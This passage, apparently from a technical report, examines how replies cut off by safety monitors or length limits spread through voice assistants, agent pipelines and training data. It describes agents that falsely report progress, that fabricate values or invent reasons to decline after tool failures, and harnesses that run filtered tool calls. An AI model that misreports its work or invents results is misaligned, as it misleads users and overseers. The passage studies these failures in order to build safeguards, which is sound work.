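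Pressing a model to conclude from unfinished text can also lead to wrong answers. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), researchers asked Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions, told it that they doubted its answer, let it reply at length and then made it choose again. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, 6% of the replies were incomplete. The model gave up a correct answer in 38.7% of the cases where its reply hit the limit, compared with 12.4% of the others. The limit can't explain the whole difference, because a model probably writes longest when it is least sure. Still, an application that asks for "just the conclusion" after a cut may get one that the model would have revised if it had finished its reply.

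### Spoken replies trimmed to what the listener heard

Developers of voice assistants have already had to solve the problem of how to record an interrupted reply, because people often talk over an assistant. A voice model generates speech faster than it plays, so when the user interrupts, the server may hold a full answer even though the user has heard only the beginning. OpenAI's Realtime API, its interface for voice applications, handles this with an instruction called conversation.item.truncate. The application reports how much audio it has played, and the server cuts the stored message there. The server also deletes the message's transcript so that the model's context contains no text the user hasn't heard.

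In practice, a reply exists in several copies, which can differ. In *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that the transcript still contained a sentence or two the user hadn't heard, often 5 to 10 seconds of speech. The next reply could then seem disjointed, because the model responded as if the user had heard everything. A developer in *Truncating Realtime Audio Transcriptions* found that the model seemed to account for roughly where the interruption fell, but the application's own transcript ran ahead of the audio and would mislead the model if the developer later used it to restore the conversation. A third thread, *OpenAI Realtime How to correctly truncate a live streaming conversation*, describes text that keeps arriving after the application has cut the sound.

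A text service that buffers its output has the same problem whenever the model has written more than the user has received. The application will keep sentences 6 and 7 of the paracetamol answer if it stores what the model wrote, but not if it stores only what it displayed.

Even when trimming makes the record match what the listener heard, the model still has to respond sensibly. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten voice models in live conversations with interruptions. Every model fell silent in at least 94% of cases, although some took several seconds. Recovering was harder than stopping. The researchers checked whether the model spoke again after the interruption and, if it did, whether its reply suited what the user had said. The last column is the product of these two rates, which gives the share of interruptions that a model handled properly from start to finish.

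| Model | Spoke again | Suitable reply, if it spoke | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 91.3% | 84.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 97.0% | 78.6% | 76% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 77.7% | 90.3% | 70% |
| Grok Voice | 80.5% | 84.0% | 68% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 44.4% | 66.9% | 30% |
| Moshi | 61.1% | 28.0% | 17% |

The other four models, all open, scored below 10%. Depending on the interruption, a suitable response could mean repeating something, adding detail, accepting a correction, asking a question, finishing quickly or following the user to a new subject. When the user changed the subject, Dong and colleagues expected the model to drop its old answer. That is polite and usually what people want, but it can leave the user without a warning the model had not yet given.

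Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026), in *When Patients Cut In*, simulated follow-up calls after cataract surgery in which a patient asks whether sensitivity to bright light is normal. A complete answer has three parts: some sensitivity is normal, severe pain or a red and painful eye needs an assessment, and sunglasses help in mild cases. The simulated patient interrupted partway through the answer, and the record kept only the words the agent had already said. The table gives the share of calls in which the agent never delivered all three parts.

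| Model | Patient says "okay, thanks" | Patient asks about something else | The same, with an instruction to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 100% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When nobody interrupted before the patient's next question, three of the models never failed and Llama failed in 4 of 30 calls. So the models could give the advice, and after an interruption the fragment was there for them to check, but they answered the new question without going back to it. Each figure comes from 30 calls, except those in the last column, which come from 10.

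An apology from the patient helped some models. When the patient began the new question with "I'm sorry to interrupt", and the agent had the instruction to resume, failures fell by 60 percentage points for Haiku, 50 for Gemini and only 10 for GPT-5.4 mini, while Llama did not improve. In another test, where the patient cut off a question about eye redness, the apology made GPT-5.4 mini do worse. The apology signalled that the model's last turn was incomplete, as a note in the record would. This is some of the closest evidence that such a note could work, but it comes from very few calls and suggests that the benefit would depend heavily on the model.

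The patients in these calls chose to interrupt, and the models weren't allowed to reason before answering. Abrupt changes of subject are also uncommon. Ellis and colleagues found only 3 among 27 overlaps in 35 real calls. After a monitor cuts off a reply, many users will ask about the missing text, which should help the model finish. But someone who wanted a yes or no about paracetamol and got a "yes" may well move on to another question, as the simulated patients did. The model could still give the warning in its next reply, but it probably wouldn't.

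Ellis and colleagues propose that software list everything the agent has to say in a call and tick off each item only once the agent has said it in full. An interruption would leave the item open, and the agent would come back to it before the call ended. They haven't tested this. The method suits a clinic, where staff know in advance what every patient needs to hear, but a general chatbot has no such list for an unexpected question.

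## Agent pipelines that receive partial outputs: documented failures and safeguards

A cut-off reply may be passed to another program. In an agent pipeline, several agents share a task, and each works from the others' output. Agents act through tool calls. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, usually in JSON, a format that puts labelled values between braces. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, then runs the tool and gives the model the result. Until the harness runs it, a tool call is only text, so a monitor or a length limit can cut it off partway like any other text.

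### How a fragment turns into a fact

Suppose a company uses three agents to handle software updates. A researcher agent looks into version 4 of a program the company uses. It first writes that version 4 fixes two bugs, runs faster and needs no other changes. Its next sentence would explain that a flaw in version 4 lets attackers take over the server through an uploaded file, but a monitor for cybersecurity risks stops the reply just as that sentence begins.

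The service returns the fragment with the stop reason "refusal". The harness copies the text, but not the stop reason, into a writer agent's prompt. The writer agent summarises the text: "Version 4 fixes both bugs, runs faster and needs no other changes. The research found no problems." A third agent, instructed to install any update without known problems, installs version 4.

Even if the third agent's harness had checked the summary's stop reason, it would have found nothing wrong, because the writer did finish its reply. Only the first reply's stop reason showed the cut. The summary also hides any abrupt ending and adds a false claim, "found no problems", that wasn't in the fragment. In dialogue-system terms, the writer has committed to text that the researcher never committed to.

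A length limit could cause the same accident, but only by chance, whereas a monitor reacts to the description of the flaw itself.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks on security tasks and identifies 170 silent failures, meaning failures that the usual checks didn't catch. It traces how security omissions at one stage passed into later ones. The agents had made these omissions themselves, so the study doesn't measure the effect of cutting off replies, but a truncated reply can pass between stages in the same way.

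### Where the stop reason gets lost

A refusal from Claude counts as a successful response, so code that checks only for errors will pass the fragment on. Even code that reads the stop reason can fail to pass it on. Anthropic's documentation has a sample function that collects a long answer by asking the model to continue whenever it reaches the length limit. If a part ends for any other reason, the function returns the collected text without the stop reason, so after a monitor's stop, the rest of the program would receive only a fragment. The same page tells developers to always check the stop reason, and samples are usually simplified, but developers do copy them.

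A pipeline can also pass on the wrong stop reason. In *fix(acp): return stopReason*, a proposed fix to the coding agent opencode, truenorth-lj (2026) reports that opencode sent connected programs "end_turn" whether the model had finished or the user had cancelled, even though the protocol had a separate value for cancellation. Here the user cut off the reply, rather than a monitor or a length limit.

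A service may send the wrong finish reason. In *Why does the chat completion API response stop early*, a post on Microsoft's forum, Eley (2024) described answers that stopped short under the asynchronous content filter but carried the finish reason "stop", which marks a normal ending. The answers were complete with the default filter, which suggests that the asynchronous filter caused the problem, although nobody in the thread confirmed this. The problem appeared only when the application used the developer's own data. If a service labels a cut-off answer "stop", even an application that checks the finish reason will treat the answer as complete.

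Correctly labelling a run as incomplete may not be enough to fix the problem. In *o3-deep-research is failed with the status incomplete*, another post on a Microsoft forum, a developer describes research runs that sometimes ended as "incomplete" because of a content filter. The same file and topic worked on other occasions. The developer couldn't tell whether the filter had reacted to the prompt, the model's reasoning or a document that the agent had fetched, and so had no way to find out what to change.

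An agent can also give a false account of its own progress. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug report about Codex in which the agent wrote that it was continuing and would return when the work was complete, but its turn had already ended and no further work took place. A user asked for a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly, and the developer replied that there was little to do except improve the model through training. The study doesn't attribute this stop to a monitor or a length limit.

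### Tool calls with missing arguments

Cutting off a tool call often breaks its JSON, and some software makes the damage harder to detect by turning the broken JSON into something valid. In *Tool Call Didn't Pass Parameters Properly*, a support thread from the voice assistant company Vapi, a model had to speak and write a tool call with nine arguments within 250 tokens. The limit cut off the call before its closing braces, and the software read the broken JSON as an empty set of arguments. The customer's server rejected the call, but a tool whose arguments are all optional might have accepted it and used its default settings.

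Other software tries to repair the JSON by adding the missing quotation marks and braces. In a discussion of such a repair for LiveKit, a toolkit for voice agents, giulio-leone agreed with a reviewer that the repaired JSON can be wrong without anyone noticing, for example if the last item in a list has lost some of its fields. The proposed alternatives were to repair the call and log a warning, repair it and let the caller decide whether to retry, or ask the model again without repairing anything. The truncation happened during streaming, and no specific cause was given.

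The model can also leave out an argument when its output isn't cut off. In one bug report discussed by Chen and colleagues, an agent built with the CrewAI framework asked another agent a question but didn't name that agent. The harness filled in an empty value, and the user received an obscure programming error. Chen and colleagues found 62 reports of unexpected arguments in four projects, and the consequences depended on the harness. LangChain usually crashed (11 of 12 cases). Gemini CLI often returned the error to the model, which then kept retrying (13 of 29). CrewAI mostly showed the raw error (5 of 7). A call cut off by a monitor would probably lead to the same range of outcomes.

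The clearest case involving a monitor comes from DeerFlow, an open-source agent system from ByteDance. In May 2026, a user asked it for a summary of the past week's political and economic news. According to DeerFlow's *Provider safety-filtered LLM responses can still trigger tool execution loops* (2026), the agent searched the web and began writing its report to a file. The model's provider then cut off the reply with the finish reason "content_filter". DeerFlow still ran the tool call in the reply because its code checked only whether a reply contained tool calls. The resulting file broke off in a sentence about Donald Trump's visit to China.

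### Retries and half-finished tasks

DeerFlow's agent tried to save the report again, and the filter cut it off in about the same place. The agent checked the file's size (2,596 bytes) and tried two other ways of writing it. DeerFlow's security check blocked one, and the other produced a warning about an unfinished command. The run ended only when someone cancelled it. The agent had treated the problem as a fault in the tool, so it kept switching tools without changing the text.

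Length limits can produce the same loop. *feat(ai-adapters,agentic): recover Write tool args truncated by max_t…* (nonoqing, 2026), a fix for another agent program, describes a research agent that hit the token limit while writing a file. The harness rejected the broken JSON, so the agent started over and hit the same limit. The fix closes the open text and braces so that the call can be read. This saves what the agent has already written, but the file will stay incomplete unless the agent learns that it has to finish it.

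An agent that automatically retries a filtered request can also make a harmless customer look like a repeat offender. DeerFlow's *Tool-Using Agents Must Handle Provider Safety Termination Signals Correctly* (2026) points out that several model providers may restrict or suspend accounts that repeatedly break their rules.

Starting again is more dangerous when an earlier step has already changed something. In another Codex case from Chen and colleagues, an agent had edited several files of a program when the harness shortened its conversation to save space and left out the edits. The agent then made a new plan as if it had just begun, and the user had to compare the files with the chat history to see what had happened. A limit on context length caused this failure, but a developer who clears the conversation after a monitor stops a reply, as Anthropic's sample code does, would leave the agent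 in the same position.

Payments and messages are harder still, because repeating them does harm. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives the example of a payment that succeeds but is never confirmed. An agent that treats the missing confirmation as a failure pays again. The same thing can happen if the monitor stops a reply when the harness has already run one call and the model is writing the next.

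### When a different model did the work

Switching to a fallback model avoids an unfinished answer, but a pipeline may then credit the work to the wrong model. For instance, a company could approve an agent based on tests that a weaker model partly carried out. This failure is possible because of how fallback works, but no bug report discussed here describes an unnoticed switch.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the institute's testing software, records both the requested model and the one that answered, marks the handover in the transcript and counts the fallbacks for each test item. Inspect also records turns that go straight to the fallback model because of an earlier refusal. The record doesn't include which policy category stopped the first model, because Anthropic's service doesn't report it when a fallback model answers.

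When a monitor stops a reply and there is no fallback, Inspect by default treats the refusal as ordinary output. The item then typically scores zero, as if the model had tried and failed. A model could appear incapable of a cybersecurity task that a classifier had prevented it from finishing. Developers can have Inspect report an error instead, but by default the first such error ends the whole test. Some agent programs also catch every error from the model and carry on, so the stop again goes unreported.

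### What bug counts can show

Like the press reports about DeepSeek, bug reports show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. Few people notice fragments that read well, so many of these go unreported.

Chen and colleagues collected 255 bugs caused by how a harness handled a model's output. Silent errors were the largest group, with 108 cases, followed by 71 crashes. Another 33 were retry loops. These figures can't give a rate for cuts, because the researchers kept only reports that had drawn enough discussion and excluded bugs that didn't depend on the content of the model's response, such as network and streaming faults. The excluded bugs may include many of the effects of a monitor stopping a reply.

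Studies of premature endings mostly concern agents that stop on their own. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) defines a failure called "incomplete workflow and premature termination", in which an agent understands its task but stops before the result is checked or complete. In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, single agents did this more often than groups on tasks whose steps depended little on each other, such as research. Groups were more prone to deadlock on tasks with many dependent steps. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises an earlier study of five multi-agent frameworks on 150 tasks, which found 14 kinds of failure, including problems with deciding when a task is finished. Neither paper distinguishes agents that stopped on their own from agents that were cut off.

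*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1,268 posts and code samples about agent bugs, describes another cause of cut-off replies. The input can contain a stop sequence, a piece of text that makes the service end the reply. A pipeline that passes documents between agents could trigger such a stop by accident.

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

Experiments can measure things that bug reports can't, because the researchers know which inputs are damaged. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up an exact value, such as an account balance, and always returned an unusable result. The model could report the failure, give a value with a warning, give a value without a warning, or decline for a made-up reason, such as a lack of permission. The researchers count the last two as dishonest.

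With a typical system prompt, 14.1% of the 688 responses in the main analysis were dishonest. None were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when it reported success and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". When the result was cut off before the requested value, 3.5% of responses were dishonest with this prompt and 10.5% with the standard prompt of smolagents, an agent framework. Each figure for a single condition comes from only 86 items.

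The low rates for truncated results are encouraging, but the test was easier than the software update case. The model had to find one particular value, so it was obvious when that value was missing. The writer agent had to summarise whatever the report contained, and its instructions didn't mention a security flaw.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested agents on results that look complete but are wrong. The agents had to find out how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The catalogue reported success even when it had ignored a condition or capped the total. Of 14 public research databases that the researchers could test for similar behaviour, six returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error.

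The harness can detect many such faults by asking additional questions. Let N be the count that the catalogue returns, F the full list of conditions, C the last condition, and G the list without C. A working catalogue must satisfy

N(F) + N(G and not C) = N(G)

For example, the number of human liver samples and the number of human samples from other organs must add up to the total number of human samples. If the true numbers are 80 and 220 but the catalogue never returns more than 100, the harness gets 80 + 100 = 180 for the two groups but only 100 for the total.

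Dip and colleagues then compared ways of acting on a failed check. The table gives averages for seven open models.

| What the harness does | Wrong answers with a faulty catalogue | Range across models | Correct answers with a working catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warns it and allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
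| Withholds the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The warning alone did very little, even though the agents noticed it. In the warned runs, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 and they mentioned the warning in 40% of their wrong answers, but they still gave the number. More capable models didn't reliably do better. A warning cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Terra's only from 62.3% to 53.9%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose slightly.

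This seems to contradict Sethi and colleagues, who found that a reported error removed dishonest answers almost completely. The results probably differ because a tool that returned an error left the model with no value to give, whereas the agents in the other study could still see a plausible number. A cut-off report is more like the second case, because most of it reads well and may be correct. If so, telling the writer agent "this report is incomplete" might not stop it from writing a confident summary, and a harness that blocks the installation would be much safer.

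Both studies also found that models do better when they have an acceptable alternative to answering. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence that required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "FAILED" before its answer, and dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Software can read this line and stop the pipeline if retrieval failed. But the model has to recognise the failure first, and a report cut off after a full sentence shows few signs of being incomplete.

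### Running only finished tool calls

DeerFlow's developers fixed their bug by making a safety stop override any tool calls in the same reply. They say the new code removes the calls before anything can run them, keeps the partial text and adds an explanation for the user. It logs the names and number of the blocked calls but not their arguments, which might contain the filtered content. Vercel, a web company, made a similar change in version 7.0.70 of its toolkit for AI applications, which no longer runs tools automatically if the model's reply ended for an unsafe reason.

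If the monitor wrongly stops a reply after a good tool call, the rule makes the harness throw away the call as well. This is usually worth it for an agent that can delete files or send money, because the task can be restarted, though the restarted task must not repeat steps already taken.

The rule also depends on a complete list of stop signals, and providers use different ones. DeerFlow recognises those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by default, but GLM, a family of Chinese models, uses the value "sensitive", which the developer has to add. A custom list replaces the default one, so a developer who adds only GLM's value turns off the protection for the others. DeerFlow's rule doesn't cover length limits either, so tool calls cut off by a length limit need a separate check. The list of values in Strands Agents' *StopReason* is open-ended, so new ones can appear at any time. It is therefore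 safer to run tools only after the few endings known to be normal than to block them after the endings known to be bad.

### Passing the stop reason along with the text

Anthropic's agent toolkit now puts the stop reason on the result of every run, so developers no longer have to search the message stream for it. But the stop reason describes only the model's last message. A run that reached its turn limit can have the stop reason "end_turn" even though the task is unfinished, so the harness also has to check the run's own status.

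Between agents, the stop reason has to stay with everything that later agents build on the fragment. A simple rule is that an output counts as complete only if its own model finished it and all its inputs were complete. With 1 for complete and 0 for incomplete, the status c of an output y made from inputs x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub> is

c(y) = s(y) · c(x<sub>1</sub>) · … · c(x<sub>n</sub>)

where s(y) is 1 if the model finished y. In the example, the writer's summary has s = 1, but the researcher's report has c = 0, so the summary gets 0 and the harness doesn't install the update.

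The drawback is that large pipelines will raise many flags. If a summary draws on 50 reports and each has a 1% chance of being cut off, the chance that at least one is incomplete is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 39%. Stopping the pipeline every time would make it almost unusable. A company could require complete inputs only before actions that are hard to undo, and send out ordinary summaries with a list of the reports that were cut off.

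### Checking the structure, and withholding what fails

In the projects that Chen and colleagues studied, developers commonly fixed bugs involving unexpected arguments by making the harness check tool calls before running them. Such checks are better at catching missing fields than missing sentences. The company could require the researcher's report to end with a field called "known problems". A report cut off before that field would then fail the check, unless repair code filled in an empty value. But if the report is cut off inside the field and the software closes the quotation marks, it passes with an incomplete warning.

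Withholding a result that fails a check prevents more errors but produces fewer answers. With faulty catalogues, SilentGuard's agents mostly said that the count couldn't be determined, and their correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The overall loss depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of 1,000 tasks meet a fault, the figures from Dip and colleagues imply about 680 correct and 220 wrong answers without the guard, and about 645 correct and 22 wrong ones with it. That looks like a good trade-off, but these figures apply to faults that the check can detect. On six new kinds of fault, the harness still released wrong counts in 24.5% of cases, down from 61.1%.

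Dip and colleagues tried to recover the lost answers automatically by having the harness recount by another method. This worked well on the faults they had designed it for, but on new kinds of fault it produced 49 wrong counts that it marked as verified. A cut-off report doesn't even have an equation to check the repair against. A second model can write a plausible ending, but the harness can't check whether the first model would have mentioned the flaw.

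### Making actions safe to repeat

Retrying makes sense after a brief fault. On a set of tasks where the fault occurred only once, sending every call twice succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. When faults persisted, sending calls twice barely helped, and it repeated bookings, payments or messages 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. When a monitor stops a reply, the effect is usually like that of a persistent fault, because the text that triggered the stop is still there.

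When the outcome of a call is unclear, Mansoor and colleagues have the harness wait, then check the actual state of the world to see whether the intended change has happened. The check can return true, false or unknown, and the harness tries again only if the answer is false. The check has to cover the whole result. For an invoice, the record must exist and contain the right number and amount, since an interrupted update can leave an empty record behind. In 300 simulated runs with an agent based on Gemini Flash-Lite, this approach significantly reduced duplicate actions, while about as many tasks succeeded as before. The main drawback is the labour of defining the intended result of every action.

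The harness also attaches an idempotency key, a code that identifies the action, to each action. If the receiving service supports such keys and gets the same one twice, it carries out the action only once. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. This prevents duplicates when the harness resends a call unchanged. After a cut, however, the model may rewrite the call. An email with one different word would get a different key, and the recipient could receive both versions. A key based on the task, such as "welcome message for customer 512", would avoid that.

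Some actions can be made reversible instead. DeerFlow's agent could have written its report to a temporary file and moved it into place only after a normal ending, which would have left no broken report. A message can't be taken back once it is sent, so the harness should hold it until the reply that contains it is complete.

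## Training experiments with truncated text

Developers can train later models on stored transcripts, so a cut can have effects long after the conversation ends. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on replies that a monitor had stopped. The closest evidence comes from training on documents split to fit a fixed length, replies that hit a token limit, and harmful replies that researchers shortened on purpose.

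### From transcript to training example

To train a model on transcripts, a developer selects some, converts each into tokens with a chat template, and decides which tokens the model should learn to predict. The effect of a cut depends on the kind of training.

| Kind of training | What the model learns from | What a cut does |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Huge collections of documents | A transcript copied from the web ends early, with no stop reason attached |
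| Imitation training | Example replies | The template can mark the fragment as a finished reply |
| Preference training | Comparisons between replies | The fragment probably loses to a complete reply, even if it was good up to the cut |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for replies that the model writes during training | The scoring program has no finished answer to score |

In imitation training, the developer can choose token by token what counts. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for the error that the training reduces:

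L = −Σ<sub>t</sub> m<sub>t</sub> · log P(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub><t</sub>)

Here x is the prompt and y<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t. The mask m<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the model should learn to write that token and 0 if the token is only context for later ones.

### How a cut becomes a false ending

Suppose the replies in a training set would all be 400 tokens long, but something cut 5% of them at random points, and the template added an end-of-turn token to each fragment. The chance that a reply ends falsely at any given token is then about 0.05/400, or 0.000125. A model that learns this rate exactly will end a new reply too early with a chance of

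1 − (1 − 0.000125)<sup>400</sup> ≈ 4.9%

So it breaks off about 5% of its own replies, even with no monitor running.

Some services exclude very unlikely tokens when they pick the next one. This could hide the problem if the cuts were random, but a monitor's cuts depend on the content. If all the replies answered the same question and every cut fell just before the same warning, the model would learn to end there 5% of the time, which is 400 times the random rate and much harder to exclude.

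These false endings would also be hard to filter out later, because the model writes the end-of-turn token itself and the service reports a normal stop reason. If each new model learned only from its predecessor's transcripts, and the monitor kept stopping 5% of replies, about 23% of the replies in the fifth set of transcripts would be unfinished (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>). This is an extreme case, since developers mix and filter their data.

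Models can learn an inserted ending from training on just one or two tokens per example. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that was still writing its reasoning notes at the limit of 40,960 tokens on 60.0% of coding problems. The developers cut its notes at 30,000 tokens, inserted the marker that closes them and had the model write an answer. They then trained the model on only the closing marker and the end-of-turn token in these examples. The share of runs that hit the limit fell to 0.1%, and the coding score rose from 28.6 to 42.5. However, the developers wanted these endings, and a fixed length is probably easier to learn than scattered cuts.

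Endings in training data can also teach models to stop too early. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) discusses translation data in which a German phrase meaning "And the lyrics continue:" is paired with the single English word "And". It argues that such examples lead translation models to expect an ending almost anywhere, even at the start. *BackPlay* (2026) describes a diffusion language model, which fills in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. The developers had padded short training examples with end tokens, and the model learned to stop too soon. Training it to predict only the first 16 of these tokens solved the problem.

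Some replies break off unfinished without reaching a length limit, so checking only for the limit would miss them. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examined Olmo-3-7B after further training. In one test on school mathematics, 78.9% of the model's responses broke off partway through the reasoning. None had reached the limit, so the model had ended them itself. The researchers didn't establish why.

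### Four ways to handle a fragment

A developer who finds a cut reply in the data doesn't have to treat it as finished.

| Treatment | What the model learns from the fragment | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add the end-of-turn token | Its text, and that a reply can end there | False endings |
| Leave the token out | Its text, but nothing about where to end | Any harmful text is learned too |
| Mask the fragment | Nothing directly, though later turns can still refer to it | Fewer examples on the subject |
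| Drop the conversation | Nothing | Later turns are lost as well |

Leaving out the end token is safe only if the model is trained on enough proper endings elsewhere. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a case where the training data had end tokens in the right places, but the software masked all of them during continued pretraining. The model then kept writing after it had answered, and in about 60% of these cases the extra text began with the marker for a new web page. A training set in which 95% of the replies are complete shouldn't have this problem.

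Shortening training replies doesn't have to make a model worse. *Dream-Coder 7B* (2025), which describes another diffusion model, reports no loss of accuracy from cutting each reply to the length of a randomly chosen one in the same batch. However, these cuts didn't depend on what the replies said.

Masking suits a cut-off reply that a later turn corrects. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* trains a model to write an answer, criticise it and revise it if necessary. The researchers masked wrong first answers, so the model learned to correct them without learning to write them. They also put an end token after the criticism only if the first answer was right. If a user asks why a reply stopped and the model explains it well, a developer could likewise mask the cut-off reply and train on the explanation.

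Dropping imperfect examples may help less than expected. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained agents on runs that a stronger model had continued. The researchers couldn't conclude that discarding failed runs improved accuracy, though it did make training cheaper. A failed run differs from a stopped one, but it too contains many good steps before it goes wrong.

The case for masking or dropping truncated replies is strongest when the monitor was right to stop them. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After six updates, the model fulfilled 87.9% of harmful test requests, up from 1.5%. The training changed its predictions most at the first few tokens, where a model normally either refuses or starts to comply. Cutting off a harmful reply leaves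 this opening in place, so even short fragments could weaken a model's safety training.

### Which replies and endings go missing

Content filters don't remove responses at random. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), researchers put 70 questions to five models in four combinations of English and Norwegian. Filters blocked 26 of the 1,400 intended responses, all of them to Norwegian prompts. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed each affected question for that model in all four combinations, so they lost 52 responses instead of 26.

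They also found 110 responses without final punctuation. About 70% were supposed to be in Norwegian, which takes more tokens than English, so Norwegian responses hit the 1,000-token limit more often. The filters removed responses according to the language of the question, while the length limit mostly cut off responses meant to be in Norwegian. A model trained on what was left would have seen fewer complete answers in Norwegian.

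Cuts can also change what a model learns to write at a particular point. Suppose 100 answers about paracetamol reach the end of sentence 9. The model continues with an overdose warning in 90 and ends without one in the other 10. The monitor reacts only to the warning. The table shows the probability that a model trained on the resulting transcripts would assign to a warning at that point, if the monitor stops 20% or 80% of the warnings.

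| Treatment of the stopped answers | Warning learned, 20% stopped | Warning learned, 80% stopped |
|---|---|---|
| End token added after sentence 9 | 72% | 18% |
| Warning not stored, end token left out | 88% | 64% |
| Whole answer dropped or masked | 88% | 64% |
| Warning stored up to the cut, end token left out | 90% | 90% |

The correct figure is 90%, and only the last treatment gives it. When 20% of the warnings are cut off, dropping those answers removes 18 with a warning and none without, which leaves 72 warnings in 82 answers, or 88%.

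The last treatment works because a monitor bases its decision to cut a reply on the text so far. If the transcript includes all the text that led to the decision, the cut doesn't distort which words seem likely at each earlier point. But if a service buffers its output and stores only what the user received, the blocked text is missing, and warnings look rarer in the transcripts than they were. Even with complete storage, if the monitor always stops at the word "overdose", no transcript contains the rest of the warning, and the model has to learn it from other sources.

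When the monitor is right, storing the blocked text means keeping harmful material, so a developer would want to sort the correct stops from the false ones first. Both kinds of stop can also cut off a reply before it reaches a good ending. A model might start to answer a dangerous question, then decline to give the details. If the monitor stops it before it declines, the transcript contains only the dangerous beginning, and a later model gets no example of declining partway through an answer.

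### Documents split during pretraining

The best-known experiment on truncated training text concerns documents. Developers commonly join all their documents end to end and split the result into pieces of equal length, which wastes no computing power but breaks many documents in two. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* that this teaches models to make things up. For example, if a split separates a program's first lines from the rest, the second piece uses names it never defines. Similarly, a summary separated from its article contains facts that nothing else in the piece supports.

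They illustrate the effect with a simple random process. The first symbol is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and each later symbol matches the first with probability p. If p = 0.9 and a sequence starts with 1, a model trained on whole sequences correctly gives the next symbol a 90% chance of being 1. A model trained on sequences without their first symbol treats the 1 as a later symbol, which may not match the missing first one, so it gives a chance of only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. It has learned to rely too little on the preceding text, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

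Ding and colleagues then trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on the same documents, arranged in two ways. One version used the usual splitting. The other packed whole documents together and split only those too long to fit in a single training sequence, which required at most 0.003% more sequences. With packing, the share of generated programs with undefined names fell from 5.10% to 2.41% on one test and from 9.52% to 3.97% on another. The model also became better at stopping. When asked for a three-sentence summary, it wrote 3.13 sentences on average, compared with 4.89 for the model trained on split documents.

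Developers have since applied the same idea to chat data. Teknium and colleagues pack whole conversations into each training sequence and prevent the model from using one conversation as context for another.

The made-up names come from missing beginnings, but a monitor removes endings, so a stopped reply doesn't refer to anything missing from the transcript. The problem can arise on the next turn if the application has deleted the fragment and the model guesses at its contents, giving a confident answer about text that appears nowhere in the transcript. Training on many such conversations could teach a model to invent what it can't find, much as split programs do. To reduce this risk, it would be better to keep the fragment as masked context.

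### Replies that hit a length limit in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same question, and training makes the better ones more likely. A length limit stops some of these replies before they reach an answer. The developer must decide whether an unfinished reply counts as a failure.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a common scoring method in which each reply is compared with others from the same group. If reply i has reward r<sub>i</sub>, its advantage is

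A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. A correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores −1.

Suppose that in a group of eight replies, four are correct, two are wrong and two were cut off. If the cut replies count as failures, the group has four rewards of 1 and four of −1, so the mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If the software excludes the cut replies, the other six have a mean reward of 1/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.94.

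| Reply | Number | Advantage if cuts count as failures | Advantage if cuts are left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| Wrong | 2 | −1.00 | −1.41 |
| Cut | 2 | −1.00 | 0 |

In the first case, the training discourages everything in the two cut replies, including reasoning that might have led to the right answer. In the second, it ignores them and treats the wrong answers more harshly. (Some software masks the cut replies but still counts them in the group's average. The other six then keep the advantages in the first column.)

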